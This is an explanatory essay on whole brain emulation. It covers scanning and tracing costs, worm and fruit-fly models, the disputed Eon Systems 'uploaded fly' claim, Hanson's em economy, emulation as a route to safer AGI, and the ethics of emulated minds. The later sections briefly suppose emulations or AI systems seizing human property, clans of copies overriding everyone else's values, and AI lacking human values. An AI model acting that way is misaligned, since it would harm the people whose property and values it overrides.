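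The slower trend has been roughly right so far. It implied that a $1 billion computer would reach 10¹⁸ operations per second in about 2023, and the American supercomputer Frontier did so in 2022 for roughly $600 million. On the same trend, the computing power for level 5 would arrive in 2049, barely early enough to support the mid-century conclusion. But these dates cover only computing. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that scanning and neuroscience were harder to forecast because no mass market was paying for them, and both have held the field back more than hardware has.

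### Recording, slicing and tracing

The procedure Zanichelli and colleagues describe starts with a living animal, because a map of the wiring does not show how the neurons behave. Researchers usually engineer the neurons to glow when they are active, then film them through a microscope. Nobody has yet recorded each spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In transparent zebrafish larvae, microscopes can follow about 80% of some 100,000 neurons, but only about once a second, roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest cells. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain.

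This is a serious problem for uploading in particular, because anyone emulating a stored brain would have to infer what each neuron did from its structure and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved challenge. They propose measuring structure and activity together in small animals, learning the rules that connect them, and applying those rules to larger brains. This approach is sensible, but it assumes that rules learned from a fish or a fly will also apply to a person.

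The next step is to fix the tissue, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image them with an electron microscope. Nobody has imaged a whole mouse brain this way at a resolution that shows every synapse. Current efforts aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain.

By one projection, which no completed scan has tested, one microscope would take 80 years to scan a whole mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images would fill about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) for a mouse and 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes for a human. If scanning time grows in proportion to the data, and a human brain produces 2,400 times as much data as a mouse brain, one microscope would need about 190,000 years to scan a human brain, and a thousand would need nearly two centuries. Merkle's 1989 plan allowed three years for a scan with a thousand microscopes.

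Faster methods could greatly reduce these numbers. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a gel until a light microscope can resolve details that would otherwise require an electron microscope. It can also label particular proteins, which electron microscopy mostly doesn't show. Researchers have used it to image entire mouse brains orders of magnitude faster than electron microscopy could, though not yet finely enough to trace all the wiring.

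Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This step has improved the most. In 2018, tracing a fly neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work. A few years later, the FlyWire project had cut this to 19 minutes of proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the full cost per neuron, including imaging, fell from $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, the roughly 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion, and the 100 billion that the roadmap assumes for a human would cost $10 trillion. Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a larval fish, so these figures are probably too low at today's prices.

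Four maps show how far tracing has got:

| Map | Tissue | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| FlyWire (2024) | Brain of one adult female fruit fly | 139,255 neurons, over 50 million synapses |
| Male fly map (2026) | Brain and nerve cord of one adult male fruit fly | About 166,000 neurons |
| MICrONS (2025) | One cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex | About 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses |
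| H01 (2024) | About one cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex | About 16,000 neurons, of which people had fully proofread 104 |

FlyWire stops at the neck, while the male map also includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, through which the brain controls the legs and wings. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, published in September 2026 with the finished paper, calls the male map the largest brain map to date. MICrONS covers a greater volume, but only 0.2% of a mouse brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. Its great advantage is that the team had also recorded many of the same neurons while the mouse was alive. H01 covers less than a millionth of a human brain.

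All four maps mainly show structure. Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes to arrive, or how the receiving cell responds electrically. A modeller has to measure these separately, take them from other studies or guess.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

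Nobody has produced a faithful emulation of the roundworm *C. elegans*, even though it should be an easy case, being a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Its wiring diagram has been available since 1986, when John White and colleagues published it after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons on printed micrographs with coloured pens. They had to combine sections from five different worms. Other teams have since mapped about ten individuals.

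Two projects began trying in 2011. Nemaload planned to use optogenetics, a way of controlling neurons with light, to find out how the worm's neurons affect one another. It ended in 2013, when the tools for stimulating and tracking neurons in a moving worm were still too crude. OpenWorm, an open collaboration, built a model of the worm from its ion channels up to its muscles. Few people had recorded from the worm's own channels, so the modellers filled many gaps with data from other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, its nervous system sends signals to the body and receives none back, and the worm cannot follow a scent or learn.

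BAAIWorm, published in 2024, closed that loop. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a soft body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. This is an advance, but the team checked the electrical behaviour of only five representative neurons against recordings, then adjusted the synapses until the network's overall activity resembled that of living worms. Many different synapse settings could produce a similar resemblance, so the zigzagging doesn't show that the model's settings match the worm's.

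The wiring diagram leaves out much of the signalling between the worm's neurons. Researchers have stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched the others respond, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled in ways that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. These chemicals include neuropeptides, small molecules of which the worm's genome encodes more than 300. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation includes them. As many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can also vary between two worms of the same age and sex.

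Researchers could also try to learn the worm's behaviour from recordings, without modelling its biology. A team led by Quilee Simeon trained neural networks on the brain activity of 284 worms and could predict that activity about 20 seconds ahead. If the error kept falling with more data as it had in their tests, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

Advocates of emulation can fairly reply that the early projects failed for lack of data and that researchers now have much better instruments. In 2023, a group of neuroscientists proposed systematically stimulating each of the worm's neurons to work out how the whole system functions, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. The history of worm emulation is therefore weak evidence that emulation is impossible, but much stronger evidence against the hope that a good wiring diagram would be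 nearly enough.

### The fly that Eon says it uploaded

Research on fruit flies has given that hope more support. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model. Every neuron follows the same rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire: it adds its inputs to a total that decays over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The number of synapses sets the strength of each connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The team fitted only one number, an overall scale for synaptic strength. Of the 164 model predictions tested, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91% matched the experiments. That is remarkable for such a crude model, although these behaviours are simple and well studied.

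The San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu also works, gave this model a virtual body. Its chief executive announced "a real uploaded animal" on 8 March 2026 in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). In the video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and eats.

Two days later, Eon Systems explained how the virtual fly worked in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). When the fly touches sugar or collects dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model, which runs for 15 milliseconds. The software then reads a small set of descending neurons, which carry commands out of the brain. The team picked this set by hand from the more than 1,000 descending neurons in a fly. One sets forward speed, two steer, and others trigger grooming. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its sensory input changes,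 and the cycle repeats.

Eon used an existing virtual body, NeuroMechFly, whose controllers had already been trained to imitate a real fly's walk, so the brain model does not compute how to move the six legs. Its descending neurons only trigger walking, turning or grooming through these controllers, and the team set the strength of those effects partly by hand. Feeding depends on a motor neuron called MN9, and Shiu's team had tuned the original model so that sugar would activate MN9 strongly. The video also shows activity in a second model, of the fly's visual system, but Eon calls this activity "decorative" because it hardly affects the fly's behavior.

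Eon acknowledges these limits, along with the absence of learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. It also says the result does not prove that structure alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour. Andregg was less careful in announcing the result, mentioning the lack of long-term memory but claiming "91% behavior accuracy" for the uploaded fly. That figure matches Shiu's result for the model without a body, but Eon does not explain it in its technical post.

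Hayworth, who had advised the company privately, said his most important advice had been not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes his complaint that the video tries to "steal that future victory" from the researchers who will earn it. Robin Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted Hayworth's first comment.

The best technical criticism is in Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. A body that can already walk will turn almost any signal, even random numbers, into something that looks like walking. The fly also usually has only one sensible thing to do in the virtual world. A short script with rules for dust and sugar could probably have produced much the same video. The foundation argues that validating an emulation requires checking how it works inside, for example whether the model's internal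 compass behaves like a real fly's.

Neuroscientists who spoke to The Verge for *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) largely agreed. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain. Alexander Bates of Harvard noted that the simulated fly does not fly, and wanted clearly defined measures of success.

Andregg stood by the claim. He told The Verge that there are different levels of uploading and that nobody yet knows how much biology an upload requires. He is right that there are levels, and Sandberg and Bostrom described a series of them in 2008. The first is a database of the brain's parts. The second is a model that produces a substantial range of a brain's basic activity, such as sleeping and waking states. The next has the full behaviour and learning ability of the species, and the last reproduces a particular individual.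 "Uploading" ordinarily refers to the last level. Eon's fly has the database and a few behaviours, so it hasn't clearly reached the second. Nobody knows anything about the habits or memories of the fly that FlyWire mapped, so nobody could check whether Eon's fly has them.

Hobbyists repeated the episode on a larger scale after the male fly map came out. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, they soon had the simulated fly playing *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had learned a single song and made little use of visual input. Some of the others trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, so the connectome itself contributed little. Because the new map includes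 the nerve cord, modellers can now follow the brain's commands down towards the muscles, which should still make serious versions of Eon's experiment much better.

### What sceptical neuroscientists doubt

The most basic doubt concerns plasticity, the changes in synapses and neurons by which a brain learns, which Eon's emulated fly lacks. A person emulated without it would never remember anyone they met after the scan. Advocates reply that the rules of learning probably depend on cell type rather than on the individual, so researchers could measure them in other brains and add them. This is plausible, but adding learning rules makes accuracy more important. Minsky argued that small errors in synapses might not matter much, but an error in a learning rule, even a slight one, would keep altering the person for as long as the emulation ran.

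Another worry is neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole populations of neurons respond. A small dose of LSD can transform a person's experience within an hour, long before it could rewire much of the brain, so two brains with the same connectome can be in very different states. One reply is that a coarse model might be enough because these chemicals act slowly and over wide areas, but some neuropeptides in the worm experiments produced responses within seconds. Sensors for use in living animals detect only a small fraction of the hundreds of such signals.

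Much of the missing information is molecular, and advocates have a better answer here because expansion microscopy may eventually show which receptors and channels each synapse has. Researchers would still need to learn how to predict a cell's behaviour from those molecules, and they have few datasets that combine structure, molecules and activity from the same animal. Success in flies may also be a poor guide to mammals. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely fixes what they do, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does comes from learning.

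Sceptics can also point to the Human Brain Project, which the European Union supported from 2013 to 2023 at a total cost of about €600 million. Its founder, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that an artificial human brain was possible within ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter of protest in 2014, and the project changed its leadership and aims. It produced brain atlases and useful software, but no emulated brain. As its defenders can say, it never tested the scan-first method, because no one had a mammalian connectome to give it. That is also a good reason to distrust anyone who promises to emulate a mammal's brain before they have the data.

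### When it might happen

Eon gives the shortest timelines. The company told The Verge that it wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, and TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026) reports that its co-founder expects people to move their minds to the cloud between 2031 and 2036. Andregg has been vaguer, saying that uploading is "still years out" and depends on funding. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave a median estimate of around 2125 for the first human emulation.

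Without a much faster way of imaging, Eon will almost certainly miss the date for its mouse target. Scanning is projected to take 80 microscope-years, so finishing in two years would require 40 electron microscopes running continuously. Tracing would cost billions of dollars at current prices. Andregg nevertheless regards scanning as a known engineering problem and considers the modelling of neurons the biggest uncertainty.

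The dates for humans are much harder to judge. They span nearly a century, and the true uncertainty is wider, because nobody knows which level of detail is necessary. In the roadmap's estimates, moving from level 4 to level 6 delays a sufficiently fast $1 million computer by 25 to 45 years. The survey's respondents may also have underestimated how much AI would speed up the work. AI has already made tracing far cheaper and should help with fitting models, but it will do less to shorten experiments on living animals, and it cannot recover information that a scan never captured. A human upload by 2036 seems very unlikely, because nearly every step would need to improve enormously at the same time. A date in the second half of the century is easier to believe, if scale separation holds.

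Results from small animals should come first and would be more informative than any of these forecasts. Researchers have recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish for two hours and are now mapping the same fish's wiring, which will let modellers test whether they can predict activity from structure in a vertebrate. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a harder test, in which researchers would teach a snail or an insect something, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation remembers it.

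## What working emulations would mean for AI, work and ethics

Most debate about uploading concerns whether it is possible and whether the copy would be conscious. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, assumes that uploading works and asks what would happen to the economy. He supposes that within about a century somebody will be able to scan a human brain and cheaply run an emulation of it, which he calls an em. He also supposes that nobody will understand brains well enough to redesign them beyond small tweaks, and that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive.

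### An economy of copies

With ems, an employer who needs a thousand programmers could copy one excellent programmer a thousand times instead of finding a thousand people, as the psychiatrist Scott Alexander explains in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another, so the number of workers grows until wages barely cover the cost of running the computer. Hanson thinks this would happen early. Once companies have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful tweaks, he expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. Biological humans would lose most jobs and live on their investments.

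Hanson expects growth to speed up because factories could make workers as well as machines. He estimates the new growth rate in two ways. First, today's machine shops and factories could produce equipment equivalent to their own in roughly one to three months. Second, if the next jump in growth is about as large as those from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, the economy would double in a week to a month. He settles on a doubling time of one month, compared with about 15 years today. At that rate the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year and 17-million-fold in two years, roughly how long he expects the em era to last.

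It would seem much longer to the ems. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed, and his typical em runs 1,000 times faster than a person. He doesn't think this speed adds much to growth, which depends mainly on how quickly factories can produce labour.

In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan calls the monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". One of Hanson's examples is a 3D printer that can print about half of its own components in three days. Caplan replies that a real economy also has zoning laws, scarce resources and things that go wrong, and that if ems were bad at any essential task, everyone would have to wait for biological humans to do it. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate.

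In the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that the same argument could have ruled out the earlier jumps, and that a city or nation that removed its obstacles might quickly dominate the world. That is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but not a doubling every month. The historical pattern consists of only two jumps. An economy also can't grow for long much faster than the slowest thing it needs, and we can't infer from the speed of a machine shop how fast anyone can open a copper mine.

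Other objections concern what the ems would be like. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't copy humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Alexander worries more about editing. An employer could keep ems on the equivalent of a permanent stimulant, or control their reward centres, so that they only ever wanted to think about the task. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that such ems would be worse workers, since breaks make people more productive and people notice problems when their minds wander. He adds that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job, is the sort of person an em economy would want to copy as he is.

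This is convincing for the first ems, because nobody would know how to improve them. Later, companies could try an edit on thousands of copies and keep whatever worked, and the most profitable version might no longer daydream.

Caplan also doubts that humans could keep their investments. Ems would live through millennia in a single human year, so even a 0.5% chance per generation that they seize human property would compound to about 40% over that year. Hanson says he offered only "a reasonable hope" that ems would respect human property.

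### The price of an em

A 2026 memo addresses whether emulation will matter for the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. By its estimate, one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a standard AI processor. At $2 per chip per hour, the chips would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

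Memory accounts for most of this. The memo puts the state of all synapses at 3 to 5 petabytes, which the chips must hold in fast memory even when most synapses are idle. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 3 petabytes would fill 37,500 of them. The lower part of the memo's range therefore looks optimistic unless engineers can compress the data.

Speed is limited because the chips must synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated brain time. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds for each step, which is probably manageable. At 100 times, they have one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and back. Hanson's typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed, which would leave a tenth of a microsecond for each step.

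If running an em costs $40,000 an hour, the memo's central figure, Hanson's "subsistence" wage would be between $40,000 and $160,000 an hour. The memo puts the cost of a senior knowledge worker at $200 an hour. Even an em that did five hours of thinking every hour, at no extra cost, would charge $8,000 for each hour of work. No ordinary employer would make a second copy, so ems would not push down anyone's wages. All the world's AI chips at the end of 2026, which the memo estimates to be equivalent to 40 million H100s, would be enough for only about 2,000 ems.

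But computing gets cheaper, and Hanson was writing about hardware that might be a century away. If the cost of computing halved every two years, an em would be as cheap as the $200 worker in about 15 years. So the running cost delays Hanson's scenario but doesn't refute his argument. Unlike the memo, Hanson assumes that other AI will still be far behind. Cheaper chips would make AI cheaper too, and the memo estimates that the 20,000 chips running one em could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. If those models can do the em's job, wages will fall towards the cost of running a model, and the em will not be able to pay for its own hardware.

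Hanson's assumption looked doubtful even in 2016. He had informally asked AI experts how far their fields had come toward human ability in 20 years. They said 5 to 10% of the way, and he concluded that the rest would take centuries. Alexander complained that Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who expected human-level AI within 50 years, and had not asked any neuroscientists about emulation. He also pointed out that engineers usually build something new before they copy the biological version, as the Wright brothers did with a plane that didn't flap its wings.

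Events have so far favoured Alexander. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading tests of AI ability often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years of release, because those models all score close to the maximum. By contrast, no emulation of any mammal can do any task.

Hanson's economic analysis may still be useful, and roughly right, even if the workers turn out to be AIs rather than ems. Anders Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, calls labour that can be copied "economic plutonium" and says the case for radical growth holds for AI as well as for ems.

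### Whether emulations should come first

The most-cited AI researchers seem to have had little faith in emulation as a route to human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey by Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. None of the respondents from the 100 most-cited authors in AI chose whole brain emulation, but 46% of those from conferences on artificial general intelligence did.

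People worried about AI safety were interested for a different reason: an emulation might be safer than AI built from scratch. Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this case in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. An emulated person would have a fairly familiar mind and would start out with human values. Emulations could also give researchers more time to work on safety. Salamon noted that the United States built an atomic bomb four years before any other country. If the leader in an AI race had a similar lead and could run emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, those researchers would have the equivalent of 4,000 years.

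On the memo's figures they would have 20 years, at a cost of about $1.4 billion for each researcher.

Salamon did not think a world of emulations would be stable. Emulated researchers could also build AGI sooner, and a dictator could keep restarting people from a saved copy made when they were loyal. She thought emulation would probably improve humanity's chances, but was least certain whether anyone could make it arrive first.

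Shulman examined another danger in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Copies of the same person may be willing to sacrifice themselves for one another, and competition would favour groups whose members did. Such a group could coordinate far better than any human organisation. This might help solve global problems or let the group override everyone else's values. Hanson also expects copies to trust one another more than family members do, but he imagines many rival clans in shifting coalitions.

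In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubted all of the supposed advantages. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, he granted that people understand human minds fairly well but said they would know much less about a modified one. An emulation might be good enough to do paid work without being accurate enough to inherit its original's values, and humans are often not very nice anyway. AI built from scratch would probably still follow, so the world would have to survive two dangerous transitions. He concluded that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but the overall effect was unclear.

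Bostrom also worried that trying to emulate brains might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying anybody's brain. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he predicted that work on emulation would "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a crude emulation. Such an AI would have much of an emulation's power but lack its main advantage, human values.

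### The revival since 2023

The idea came back as AGI began to look closer. In 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies, held a workshop on emulation in the hope that a concentrated effort could achieve it soon enough to help with AI safety. Randal Koene was one of the speakers. Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, has since become the boldest in the field.

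Forecasts suggest that AGI will arrive decades before human emulation. Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, while the median forecast in the latest large survey of AI researchers was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Both dates are well before the neuroscientists' median of around 2125 for a human emulation.

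AGI might speed up emulation, but the memo argues emulation would still take about a year or more. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can experiment on them. After that, researchers would have to scan and test at least one mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it, and the human scan would take another two to four months. Six months would be possible only if almost everything worked the first time.

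The memo also questions what use emulations would be by then. Language models have already learned a good deal about human values from text, and researchers can interview people, which doesn't kill them as scanning their brains for emulation would. A slightly inaccurate emulation might behave like someone drunk or insane. The best remaining case for emulations is a world in which governments halt AI development long enough for emulations to catch up. The memo gives this a 1% probability, the product of a 10% chance that emulations would be useful and a 10% chance that such a halt would be politically possible.

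Those two numbers are guesses, and the point about values is weaker than the point about timing. A model that can describe human values may not act on them, whereas a faithful emulation of a kind person would be kind. But that advantage only helps if the emulation exists when people need it.

A harsher critic argues that the research is likely to do harm. For many years, researchers would produce only partial emulations, such as accurate models of single neurons or of the rules by which neurons learn. AI companies could use these immediately, well before anyone had an emulation with human values. Filling the gaps with machine learning would make this worse, because the result might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then gradually turn into something else. On this view, emulation research is harmful until it succeeds completely, and it will probably stop short of that.

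Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports Koene and Sandberg's reply that emulation research may not help AI very much, because copying a brain need not involve understanding its algorithms. This argument is strong for connectomics, and even the critic thinks that mapping the wiring may be harmless. It is weaker for plasticity, because an emulation must be able to learn to be of much use, and an AI company would want the rules of learning.

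The memo is no friendlier to emulation, but it offers a better defence. It estimates that spending $100 million on the field would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes so little to current AI. The critic would say that neuroscience has contributed little because it has not yet got very far. Even so, AI companies are advancing quickly without brain data and probably don't need it much, so the harm seems likely to be small unless the research goes unexpectedly well.

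### What people might owe an emulation

Researchers will emulate animals before people, and they will make many bad versions before a good one. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg treats the moral status of an emulated animal as uncertain and proposes judging its treatment by analogy with the original. If a real mouse can suffer, researchers should assume that an emulated mouse might suffer too. A laboratory that would anaesthetise a living mouse before surgery should do something equivalent for the software. This precaution takes little effort when the emulation is good, but it is harder to apply to a faulty one, which might be in distress without showing the signs that a mouse would show.

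There are more ways to wrong an emulated person. Suppose Ada's emulation runs in a company's data centre. She loses no more from being paused overnight than she would from sleeping, but if the company pauses her for 40 years, everyone she loves may be dead when it restarts her.

Copying Ada without permission creates another person who remembers her life and may end up working for a thief. Hanson expects most ems to fear "mind-theft" because it could lead to torture, slavery or the exposure of their secrets. This makes computer security a moral problem. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that open research would make emulation safer if the computers running emulations can be secured, but might make it more dangerous if they cannot. They tentatively favour openness.

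Editing undermines consent. If the company edits Ada until she enjoys 18-hour days, she will sincerely say she is glad it did, but she would say so whether or not the change was good for her.

Deletion is the hardest case, because Hanson's economy relies on it. Most of his ems are temporary copies that do a short task, often lasting about an hour, and then end. He thinks they would see this as forgetting part of the day rather than as death. If Ada agrees to it at breakfast and her copy still agrees at the end, the loss may be small, at least for anyone who accepts Parfit's view of survival. But if the copy changed its mind before then, it would be a person who wanted to go on living, and Ada's earlier consent would do little to justify deleting it.

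None of this matters if software has no moral status. Caplan (2016) predicts that most people, and therefore most legal systems, would not see ems as human, and that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves". This is mainly a forecast about attitudes, but Caplan also accuses Hanson of assuming without argument that ems are as human as anyone else. Someone who agrees with Searle, or with Tononi about conventional computers, could go further and say that deleting Ada's emulation wrongs nobody.

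Hanson replies that slavery would bring little extra profit, since free ems would already work for little more than their running costs, and that torture doesn't make people creative. He may be right about profits, but ems would still have little protection, because an em that earns just enough to rent its hardware cannot easily quit.

The best evidence of informed opinion is a survey of 67 researchers and forecasters in early 2025, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which defines a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The participants gave these median probabilities:

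| Type of system | Could have experiences in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations, including emulations | 88% | 15% |
| Machine-learning systems | 70% | 50% |
| Other systems, such as brain-like chips | 85% | 10% |
| None, because nobody ever creates one | – | 20% |

They considered emulations the most plausible candidates for consciousness but expected machine learning to produce conscious software first, mainly because it already exists and is improving quickly. If they are right, societies will decide how to treat conscious software before any emulated person can join the debate.

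The 88% figure is probably too high to represent experts in general. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably favours people who take the idea seriously. They also cite a 2020 poll in which only 36% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, though it was the most popular view. But a much lower figure would still support Sandberg's caution, since few people would operate on a mouse without anaesthetic even if they thought there was only a 30% chance that it could feel pain.
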